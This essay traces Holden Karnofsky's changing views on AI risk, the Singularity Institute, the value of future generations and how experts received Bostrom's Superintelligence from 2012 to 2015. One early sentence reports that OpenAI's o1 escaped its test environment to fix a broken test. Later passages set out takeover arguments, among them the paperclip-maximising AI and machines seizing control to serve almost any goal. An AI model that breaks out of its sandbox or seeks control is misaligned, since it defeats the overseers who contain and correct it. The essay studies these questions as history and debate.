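At first, language models seemed to support Karnofsky's view. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and the first version of ChatGPT (2022) mostly wrote text that people could use or ignore. They had also gained most of their abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, not by acting. But in the spring of 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, which is very similar to Tallinn's master program. It prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, reports the result to the model and repeats.

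AI companies then began training models to work as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that agents make business sense because users want them. It also argues that training models to be more effective makes them more like agents. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. By 2026 people were routinely giving language models whole programming projects. The car example is also out of date, because a sister company of Google now runs driverless taxis.

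Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or operate a computer, depending on the software around it. But he was wrong to expect that people would mostly leave out the second step, and Tallinn better predicted how people would use AI. The first step also differs from what Karnofsky imagined, because a language model does not usually score every option and show the results for inspection, as a route planner can.

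Some researchers still want to build tools. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain the world and answer questions about it, with estimates of its uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. They hoped it could speed up research, including safety research, and check AI agents' proposed actions and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky had hoped for similar help from a tool-AGI, but he expected ordinary software development to produce one, so he saw less need for specialists in AI safety. Bengio's group proposed a special research effort because the industry was building agents instead.

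### A scenario with too many conditions

Karnofsky thought SI's scenario was more conjunctive than it seemed, meaning that more things had to be true for it to happen. In particular, he thought a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would probably matter only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to a machine better than people at everything. Extra conditions make a scenario less likely. If five independent conditions each have an 80% chance, all five will hold only about a third of the time.

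Karnofsky expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another. These programs might improve human thinking about AGI so much that all the earlier theory became useless well before anyone built one. If a sudden jump did happen, intelligence and Friendliness might be hard to separate in practice. Programmers judged Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's voice assistant Siri by whether it helped people. A program that did things its makers disliked would count as a bad program. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would eventually seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

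He therefore expected SI's work to have no effect on the risk of human extinction. If it had any effect, he expected it to raise the risk, because SI favoured AI agents.

Muehlhauser replied that SI's case did not depend on a single scenario. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, but would not necessarily do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and it should start soon because the problems might take a long time to solve. He said this argument did not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. SI wanted a team of experts to study whatever kinds of AI seemed likely and to judge which research future developments might make obsolete.

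Karnofsky's forecast has been half right so far. AI companies shape their models' behaviour largely with human feedback and written guidelines, and SI's mathematical theories have played little part. But whether an AI system will pursue the goals its makers intended has become a major research question rather than an irrelevant one.

### The case against the organisation

The Singularity Institute could not meet GiveWell's usual standard of evidence, so Karnofsky had to judge its people instead. He warned that some readers might find this mean-spirited.

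Karnofsky began with SI's arguments, which he thought a competent organisation would have made more clearly, and then turned to its supporters. In 2011 SI's staff had told him that the investor Peter Thiel supported them and had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year. But Karnofsky could find no public statement by Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil endorsing SI's specific views. After watching both men speak at SI's conference, he suspected they disagreed with SI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

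Karnofsky still thought that if SI had argued such important claims well, they would have won more impressive support. In 2016 he recalled on Open Philanthropy's website that the tool-agent distinction had seemed a strong candidate for the experts' unstated reason not to worry. He later decided that they had no such reason.

He also thought SI avoided feedback loops. Its plans contained few goals outsiders could measure it by, apart from basic ones like designing a new website and vague ones like publishing more papers. It still lacked the kind of achievements he had asked its staff about in 2011.

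SI and its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, and SI was setting up a separate group to teach rationality. As evidence, people pointed Karnofsky to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on the subject. He had read most of them and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards, wealth or power. He thought SI's overconfidence was already doing harm, because SI often blamed people's irrationality for their rejection of its arguments instead of improving the arguments. Its staff also seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI, such as blog posts, rationality training and popular books.

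Finally, someone had stolen $118,803 from SI, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009, but Muehlhauser dated it to 2010 in a comment under the critique. Karnofsky saw it as a major failure of hiring or financial controls and had not found a satisfactory public explanation from SI.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. In the same comment he listed what SI had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. When he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser answered that many of them came from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits, and that the obstacle had been a gap in general rationality, not a lack of money. Yudkowsky replied that he meant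 only that donations had kept SI going long enough to find someone like Muehlhauser.

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under Muehlhauser's reply that the board had expected to lose support by reporting the theft. It did so anyway, partly because it felt it owed donors honesty, and partly because people who steal from charities often move from one to the next until someone reports them. SI still had no outside audit, and Muehlhauser said it was interviewing bookkeepers to get the accounts ready for one.

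He defended SI's choice of activities, arguing that a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, so SI had first needed to build a movement that could supply the money and researchers. He also doubted that worldly success was good evidence of rationality, because psychologists had found only a weak connection between the two. Karnofsky thought the connection was strong among people as privileged as SI's supporters.

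Their main disagreement was about how good an organisation had to be. Muehlhauser had answered the objection about conditions by describing SI's mission more broadly, as work on whatever might reduce the risk from AI. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission required a more impressive team, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by. Dai asked him what achievements would be enough, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if SI's donors held back their money. This was a fair challenge, since dangerous AI might be developed before any charity met GiveWell's standards.

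### What Karnofsky accepted

Despite his criticism of SI, Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that could lead to human extinction, a relatively promising cause, and said that GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors committed to the cause put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could later make grants to better organisations. He thought that withholding money this way would give SI a reason to improve, though he also thought it should have some funding.

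He also mentioned three common doubts about AI risk: AGI might be too far off to matter yet, it might be less powerful than SI expected, and even an Unfriendly AI might rather negotiate with people than attack them. He noted that humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it and might prefer an honest deal with them if one were possible. But he wrote that if these had been his only objections, he would have found SI's case strong enough to justify investment.

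That is his clearest statement in 2012 of what would have changed his mind about SI's argument. He needed convincing answers about Friendly AI, tools and the number of conditions. All three concern how AI would work and how people would build and use it, although his own answers also relied on his judgement about untested plans. He would still have been very wary of SI as an organisation, but his complaints there were about its competence and the evidence for it. He also repeated his rejection of arguments from tiny probabilities, an objection to a way of reasoning. He did not write that future people count for little, and he did not need that premise to reach his conclusion.

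Karnofsky came closest to a moral disagreement two months later, in the comments. Muehlhauser had quoted Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind. Karnofsky wrote that he disagreed, and guessed that this came from deep differences in worldview related to the debate over Pascal's mugging. He did not say whether he doubted the value of future lives or the calculation based on it.

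## What Karnofsky said about future generations in 2014

In 2014 Karnofsky explained that he had doubts about both parts of Bostrom's argument, the value of creating future lives and the estimate of how many there could be. He met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 16 January, and the transcript is Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. The three then continued the argument by email, and Muehlhauser announced an edited version of the exchange on 21 February in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy* (2014). On 3 July Karnofsky set out his position for GiveWell's readers in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*. He spoke for himself, though he thought most of the staff would accept most of what he wrote.

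### Saving lives and creating them

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote that he valued future people equally with present people, but was not sure that creating a future person was as good as saving the life of a present one. Someone may think, for example, that poisoning a child who will be born in 2300 is as bad as poisoning a child today, yet see no loss if nobody is born in 2300. The distinction matters because, on Bostrom's account, the worst thing about extinction is that it prevents enormous numbers of people from ever existing.

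Karnofsky had explained this doubt in January by comparing the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He very much wanted to clean off the dirt, which stood for present suffering. Making the painting bigger might increase its value to him only up to a point. He might value adding a happy life today at a fifth of saving a life, and still think a vast happy civilisation only three times as good as one of seven billion people. He offered this as a guess, since nothing in his experience had tested his morality on billions of future generations.

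Karnofsky's curve did not flatten early. He said that a civilisation with about a thousand times today's population, in which life went as well as it could, would be worth more than saving everyone now alive. The painting analogy was also consistent with what he had told Kaas in 2013, when he refused to cap the value of saving lives, because the analogy was about creating lives.

Yudkowsky tried to show that the analogy would also justify unacceptable conclusions. He imagined a common chemical that gives people painless, fatal heart attacks, and somebody in the past who sees no point in cleaning it up because longer lives only make the painting larger. Karnofsky said he would probably disagree with that person, but would be less sure if the clean-up made lives a hundred times longer. He could have answered more easily that the victims would exist either way, so sparing them is closer to saving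 lives than to creating them. Instead he said that thought experiments this exotic rarely changed his mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that a donor to the local symphony could dismiss the case for deworming in the same way, and Karnofsky agreed but was not much bothered.

### Why he would not let the largest number win

In January Karnofsky used "N lives" for the idea that the far future is worth some enormous number of lives, and that bringing it about is as good as saving that many people, or a reasonable fraction of them. He called this very questionable, partly because he had doubts about creating lives and partly because he thought the number was guesswork. He suspected that most technically informed people did not expect humanity to colonise the stars, but said he would easily change his mind if he learned otherwise.

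Karnofsky would not put a probability on the idea. In the emails he declined to say that it had as little as a one in ten billion chance of being correct, but he also denied that a higher chance would require him to accept its conclusion. This sounds evasive, and he admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" on the subject. He explained that he had looked into the situation in Africa and could see a way to do a lot of good there, but did not know how to begin looking into the far future.

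One of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell thought that nobody there could affect the far future and that they should deal with present suffering. An ordinary expected-value calculation always favours the opposing view, because the estimated value of helping future generations is so much larger. Karnofsky gave the two views closer to equal weight. He would choose based on a very large estimate only when it was robust, meaning that he understood the subject well enough to trust it.

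Yudkowsky answered with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar and has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. Each ticket does ten dollars of damage on average, but people who weigh each possibility only by its probability, and ignore how bad it is, will keep buying tickets. Karnofsky replied that he treated robust probabilities differently from speculative ones, and in the lottery everyone knows the odds. His reply deals with the lottery but gives little guidance about the kind of danger they were arguing about, which was both enormous and hard to estimate. Yudkowsky did not think his own case depended on the answer, because he put the probability of the AI scenario he feared above 50%.

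Karnofsky also complained that people kept citing Bostrom's essay as proof that existential risk was the best cause, although Bostrom had not discussed whether anyone else was already dealing with it. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that this question mattered. Karnofsky's preliminary impression was that the risks were badly neglected. He called work on them a great opportunity and said he would want to start funding it even if he had less money than Good Ventures. His interest therefore did not depend on accepting the astronomical waste argument.

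Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether he would do anything differently if he accepted the astronomical stakes. Karnofsky said that five years earlier it would have changed little. Now it would make him less interested in relieving short-term suffering and "a little bit more confident" about concentrating on AI and the far future, but he did not expect a huge change. In July he wrote that valuing future generations highly might well lead to the same actions as valuing them overwhelmingly. But in the same post he said that without his concern for future generations he would probably have favoured the global poor and been far more interested in animal welfare. By his own account, then, his priorities depended much more on whether he counted future generations than on whether he accepted Bostrom's numbers.

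### Catastrophes short of extinction

Karnofsky began the January meeting by saying that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and that it was a mistake to be interested in existential risks. He acknowledged in his summary for MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* that some of the argument that followed was a misunderstanding. He had taken "existential risk" to mean an event that kills everyone more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used Bostrom's broader definition, which also covers a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

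They still disagreed after clearing this up. Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and steep since the Industrial Revolution. He said that nobody really understood what had caused the rise, so a disaster that did unprecedented damage might end it for good without killing everyone. He then drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large area for catastrophe and a thin slice for extinction. He saw little use in separating extinction from other catastrophes when so much guesswork was involved. Yudkowsky replied that if one event has a 90% chance of ruining humanity's long-term prospects and another has a 1% chance, the first matters 90 times as much. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the chances so precisely.

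Beckstead worked out a fuller version of the argument in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He compared events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. If, for illustration, a pandemic of the smaller kind were 100 times as likely as one that killed everyone, and civilisation had a 1% chance of never fully recovering from the smaller one, the two would threaten the long-term future equally. Past disasters offer little reassurance about recovery, because the Second World War killed 2–4% of the world's population and the 1918 flu 3–5%, while the Black Death killed a far larger share but struck before rapid progress had begun.

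Beckstead wrote this for people who think the far future matters more than anything else, a view he had defended himself. So Karnofsky's preference for the broader term isn't evidence that he cared less about the future than his critics did. But the argument is weakest for AI, which Beckstead treated as a possible exception. He quoted Muehlhauser's point that people in well-stocked bunkers could survive a plague or a nuclear war, but a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors.

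### Bed nets and the far future

Karnofsky also said that caring about the far future, however much, does not settle which cause to fund. He had begun to make this case the year before in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, a post about the indirect results of helping people. Life had improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and he thought this was partly because healthier and richer people are freer to take on new problems. The indirect benefits of a donation might therefore be much larger than the direct ones.

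When Beckstead questioned this in the comments, Karnofsky gave an example with two problems:

| | Lives saved if solved | Donor's chance of solving it | Expected lives saved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem X | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Problem Y | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Y looks ten times better. But suppose that each person saved has a 1% chance of trying to solve Y, with the same odds of success as the donor. The thousand people saved by solving X would make about ten attempts at Y, which gives a 1% chance of solving it and saving a million people. Karnofsky concluded that X was the better choice by a factor of about ten. He seems to have forgotten that the donor has only a 10% chance of solving X. Including that chance, working on X saves on average 100 people directly and 1,000 indirectly, so the two choices are almost equal.

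Beckstead objected, for a different reason, that the example relied on an unusual case. He thought indirect benefits are normally roughly proportional to direct ones, so counting them does not change which problem is more important. He later allowed that the model might fit problems where success is all or nothing and changes the world, and Karnofsky agreed that it fitted only those. The philosopher Toby Ord commented that showing that indirect effects are good does not come close to showing that they are large. Karnofsky conceded that he had no conclusive argument about their size.

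In July 2014 he relied more on history. The developments that had most helped later generations, such as the steam engine, seemed to have come from people pursuing definite, near-term goals, and he knew of few great successes by people acting on theories about the distant future. He also thought that organisations doing tangible work learn more and gain influence. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had themselves suggested that the greatest benefit of supporting GiveWell's charities might have been GiveWell's growth.

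This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The builders of steam engines were not trying to save as many lives as possible per dollar, so their success supports working on useful inventions more than it supports buying bed nets. Few people have tried to plan for the distant future, and a prevented catastrophe leaves little trace. In January, Yudkowsky had also questioned Karnofsky's belief that the world was getting better at handling strange emergencies. The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and arranged for Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter of warning. Yudkowsky suspected that no president would read such a letter now.

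Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also worried that economic growth might speed up AI more than AI safety work, because AI research is easier to divide among many teams. Karnofsky was more confident that growth was good. In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2013 Coefficient Giving post, he had argued that faster development was probably safer than slower development, even where development itself creates the danger.

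Yudkowsky's main objection in the emails was that it was "wildly unreasonable" to expect a donor looking for the most lives saved per dollar in the short term to happen to find the charity that does most for the far future. He allowed that that charity might have nothing to do with existential risk, and might never have heard of it, but he was sure it was not the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), the bed net charity that GiveWell recommended.

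Karnofsky answered that he was not claiming this, though he found it less unreasonable than Yudkowsky did. He was talking about donors who knew a lot about aid and very little about the far future. He said that if a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping Africa as much as possible, he would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. Many of GiveWell's followers had about two hours a year to decide where to give, and he thought AMF was a rational choice for them even if they cared about future generations. Yudkowsky found this much more reasonable and asked him to make the distinction very clear in future.

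Yudkowsky still worried about where such modesty could lead. In 2009 he had suspected that economists understood the economy too poorly for the American government's rescue measures to do any good. By 2014 he believed that if officials had shared his doubts and done nothing, the country would have been in another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that he would never have told the Federal Reserve to give up, because it was the institution best placed to act. But he said that if Yudkowsky had been put in charge of it in 2009, Yudkowsky should have immediately handed control back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

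The narrower claim is easy to defend, but it supports giving to bed nets only while the donor remains uninformed. A grantmaker with a research staff and a billionaire's money can learn about the far future, and Karnofsky did not deny this. He expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than AMF, but he did not know which unusual project it was and thought AMF was a better choice than a random guess.

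### Beckstead's case from weaker premises

Beckstead thought Karnofsky was making the moral question harder than it needed to be. Beckstead had been a summer analyst at GiveWell and had recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013), starts from the possibility that humanity will survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which would make the expected value of the future astronomically great. He argued that if some present actions would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, then doing what is best for that course matters most.

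The course of the future includes both whether anyone survives and how well things go. In a follow-up exchange in 2014, Beckstead asked Karnofsky to imagine that bad management of climate change, or a slightly flawed AI, made the future 1% worse forever. He argued that in a big enough civilisation this loss could outweigh any short-term benefit, even if creating a life is not worth any fixed fraction of saving one. Philosophers have since developed both points. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) derives a similar conclusion from a still wider range of moral views, and in *Better Futures* (2025) MacAskill looks for ways to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

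Karnofsky thought Beckstead was probably right about the far future, but struggled to see how this related to existential risk. General human progress, and perhaps AMF, seemed to him to be the way to make the future 1% better. He would still need the premise about creating lives to believe that everything depended on whether humanity colonised the stars. Beckstead agreed that his argument favoured broad improvements more than Bostrom's did. When Yudkowsky asked how AMF could make the long-term future 1% better, Karnofsky said he had not thought about it much. He also did not address Beckstead's second example, in which a flawed AI does permanent damage without killing anybody. The risk of such damage is a reason to work on AI safety that does not depend on the value of creating lives.

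Beckstead's argument works only if the value of the future keeps growing with its size. If that value levels off, as in the painting analogy, and the whole future is worth only three times as much as a happy civilisation of seven billion, then present concerns could easily outweigh the loss of 1% of it. Beckstead spent a chapter of his dissertation arguing against such views. But he admitted that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis imply what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He found no solution and recommended that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully", which is fairly close to Karnofsky's refusal to decide simply by the largest number.

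The two men also tested how much the size of the future matters in practice. Karnofsky suggested that valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's current population would lead to most of the same conclusions as Bostrom's figures. Beckstead at first thought that at this value nobody would bother to build refuges for surviving a global disaster, but he withdrew the claim after working through an example. He assumed a population of ten billion, a 1% risk of extinction, and a billion-dollar refuge that removes a thousandth of that risk. At five times the population, the refuge would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, though Beckstead doubted that real refuges would do so well.

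If the refuge gets credit only for the ten billion people already alive, its cost rises to $10,000 per life, ten times the roughly $1,000 that Kaas had assumed for aid. On these numbers, a modest concern for future generations lowers the refuge's cost per life to twice that of aid. The refuge would still have to remove more than twice as much of the risk to save lives more cheaply than aid.

### Whether his moral view moved

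Karnofsky had held the same combination of views in 2013. That April, in GiveWell's *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics*, he listed the value of creating a life among the questions on which the staff were unsure or disagreed. Four days later he told a commenter that the staff did not consider future lives intrinsically less valuable than present ones. In August, GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) said that further research was unlikely to settle some questions, such as how enabling a birth compares with averting a death.

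That month he also discussed long-run effects on a call with Beckstead and others, which jefftk (2013) transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. Karnofsky called such questions very important but feared that GiveWell would try to answer them without making progress. He thought it very unlikely that he would drop a promising, uncrowded cause because of a rough calculation about what would happen in thousands of years.

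In July 2014, Karnofsky said that most of GiveWell's impact may fall on future generations. This is partly a claim about facts, though it sounds like a stronger commitment. Someone who fully valued future people but thought that the effects of aid die out within a decade would reject it. Karnofsky had already suggested in May 2013 that indirect benefits might swamp direct ones, so the 2014 statement need not reflect any change in his values.

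GiveWell's definitions of global catastrophic risk show a small sign of a change in emphasis. In May 2013, in GiveWell's *Possible global catastrophic risks*, Karnofsky described a global catastrophe as something that threatens progress in living standards. By June 2014, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, his colleague Alexander Berger was defining the risks by their power to change humanity's very long-term course. The two definitions cover many of the same events, but the newer one makes the far future the reason for caring about them.

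Karnofsky was therefore concerned about future generations before he made AI a priority, and this already influenced which causes interested him. The weight he gave that concern could still have grown between July 2014 and May 2016. He never expressed it as a number, and he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was not at all confident about his values. Wiblin (2018), interviewing Beckstead in *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, remarked that effective altruists had moved distinctly towards long-term causes since 2012 without many new arguments for doing so. But Karnofsky said in September 2016 that he had changed his mind on three issues, and the worth of future people was not one of them.

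Karnofsky's beliefs about AI in early 2014 are harder to reconcile with the later decision. In January he said that AGI, if it came, was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Yudkowsky asked whether their whole disagreement might come from their different pictures of AI, and Karnofsky thought that was possible. In the emails, Karnofsky accepted that AGI might arrive within 50 years but was less sure that it would transform the world. He trusted MIRI least on exactly what the dangers were and what skills were needed to deal with them.

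But Karnofsky also wrote that he would probably end up supporting MIRI "or something at least as weird". Muehlhauser said he would be surprised if a thousand hours of research on global catastrophic risks did not bring Karnofsky round to MIRI's view that AI and biosecurity were the biggest problems.

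## How the reception of Superintelligence changed his view of expert silence, 2013–2015

Muehlhauser expected research to bring Karnofsky round to MIRI's view of AI. But Karnofsky assumed that such an important topic would have experts, and that if they did not endorse MIRI's claims, they probably had strong counterarguments, even if he did not know what those were. In the account that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he recalled that in the early years he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas and had treated the lack of expert endorsements as the most important evidence about them.

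People often reason like this, and usually they should. If a stranger recommends a diet for arthritis and no rheumatologist endorses it, you can reasonably ignore it without studying the biochemistry. But you are assuming that rheumatologists have heard of the diet and thought about it. If they haven't, you can learn very little from their silence.

### What researchers told GiveWell

Karnofsky began to doubt the inference after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's topics or were reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

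Some people with technical training did have concrete objections. In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser with Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failures implausible. They also thought that people could probably build a system that only answers questions, and could examine its internal state fairly easily. Yet both men later advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk and suggested research that might reduce it, so they evidently did not think their objections were reason to dismiss the subject.

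In January 2014 GiveWell began a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserved a longer one. According to the resulting report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. Berger interviewed three professors, two of them with Steinhardt.

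Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he ranked computer viruses and disputes over private data as more serious problems, and said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He pointed out that criminals profit from better viruses, but researchers have little incentive to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run, if AI systems became too sophisticated for people to follow their decisions, and he thought researchers should consider such questions at least a little.

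Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, was already worried about AI risk and gave the most direct answer to GiveWell's question. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he listed reasons why his colleagues paid the subject so little attention. It had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers who believed in the benefits of AI sometimes saw warnings about its dangers as technophobic attacks, and studying distant risks would take time from their current projects. He thought the main obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", had suggested to him that few of his colleagues were interested in where major advances would eventually lead.

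In April Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University told Berger he saw no evidence that machines would improve themselves in an accelerating chain reaction, though he did not rule it out. He explained in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that most learning systems run out of memory. CALO, an AI assistant he had helped to build for the US military's research agency, filled its disks in about a week. He also saw little economic incentive to automate tasks that people already do well. But he compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, who might not be the best people to judge whether others would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

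None of the reasons Russell gave for his colleagues' silence is an argument that the risks are small. He was not neutral, since he already advised a Cambridge centre on existential risk and was explaining why other people did not share his concern. But the other two professors supported part of his account. Mitchell said there was little focused discussion of the subject, and Dietterich recalled that an expert panel he had sat on had produced few concrete results. Both readily gave objections when Berger asked, but neither claimed that the field had studied the question and settled it. They were wrong about the incentives, since the largest technology companies now compete to build general-purpose AI, but in 2014 their argument was a reasonable one for giving the subject low priority.

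By June, Berger and Karnofsky had drawn different conclusions. Berger was inclined to defer to majority expert opinion, and most academic researchers did not seem to consider powerful autonomous agents a substantial risk. He still thought the cause might be promising, partly because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported the majority's lack of concern. He suggested funding one, even if it concluded that the majority was right.

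In a note in Berger's post, Karnofsky wrote that he found the cause substantially more promising than Berger did. GiveWell was trying to work out whether so few people were working on the problem because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or whether people were failing to act when action might well help. Karnofsky guessed the latter, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. He had therefore begun to doubt the hidden counterarguments before Bostrom's book came out in July.

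In the note, Karnofsky accepted that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think that little preparatory work was worth doing yet, but he considered the stakes large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". He did not say whose lives he was counting. Berger's post gave two reasons why global catastrophic risks might be so important. The first was that new technologies could make a catastrophe much more likely than natural hazards do. AI could qualify for this reason alone. The second was that even a very unlikely catastrophe could matter a great deal to someone who gives future generations enough weight.

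### The book and its critics

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that machines that matched people at most intellectual work might soon far surpass them. Such a machine could have any final goal, however trivial, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to interfere. In one of his examples, an AI that manages a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into them.

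Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted much positive attention, including from public figures, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents. Friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

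This last observation is the most telling, because researchers could not have had an unstated rebuttal to a point they had never heard. The warm reception mainly showed that Karnofsky had misjudged the mood of the field, since researchers can praise a book without checking its argument, or pan it because it sounds like science fiction. His evidence that researchers hadn't heard the point was second-hand, though, and came from friends describing their colleagues.

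Many people did object in public. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with comments from 18 scientists, writers and technologists. Lanier (2014) imagined swarms of cheap 3-D-printed drones killing people. He thought it would not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them, because the drones do the harm. He thought society would have to find a way to control such devices, and he saw the fear of autonomous AI as a distraction from that political problem.

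The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who feared AI were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since being smart is not the same as wanting power. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that they seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips. Muehlhauser replied in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He agreed with Pinker that a clever machine need not want power for its own sake, but argued that taking control would help it with almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi. He told Smolin that he and Bostrom did not rely on Moore's law and expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers, whose median answer in a recent survey was a 50% chance by 2050. He thought Lanier's argument was like saying that humans rule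 the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence.

The philosopher John Searle argued in his review of the book that computers cannot set out to destroy anyone, because they have no consciousness and therefore no real motives. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that Bostrom was worried about machines that plan well, whether or not they have feelings about their plans.

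The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a better objection, based on how hard the engineering is. People had been flying winged machines for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Engineers did it by working out the mathematics of the manoeuvre, and more computing power alone would not have been enough. Brooks thought general AI would need similar insights, and that we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have machines with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. He cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI as evidence that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far away.

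In its August 2015 report, GiveWell called the Edge discussion broadly representative of the arguments against worrying about AI, and found those arguments "largely unconvincing". The staff agreed with Russell, who had written on Edge that many critics were answering bad arguments about conscious, evil machines and ignoring the better ones. Russell argued that a system pursuing a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. If a factory's owners tell an AI to minimise costs and forget to mention the river, it may fill the river with waste.

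Russell's argument answers Searle and Pinker well, but it does not address Brooks's doubts about timing. The Edge discussion was also a poor place to look for hidden expertise, because only two of the 18 commenters, Brooks and Russell, were prominent AI researchers, and they disagreed.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

GiveWell paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Steinhardt and his colleague Howie Lempel attended for Open Philanthropy. In an open letter that followed, the signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the three founders of the AI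 company DeepMind. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a programme of such research, which Open Philanthropy later co-funded.

In its March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update". Its staff thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise believed AI posed real risks and that useful research could be done to prepare for them.

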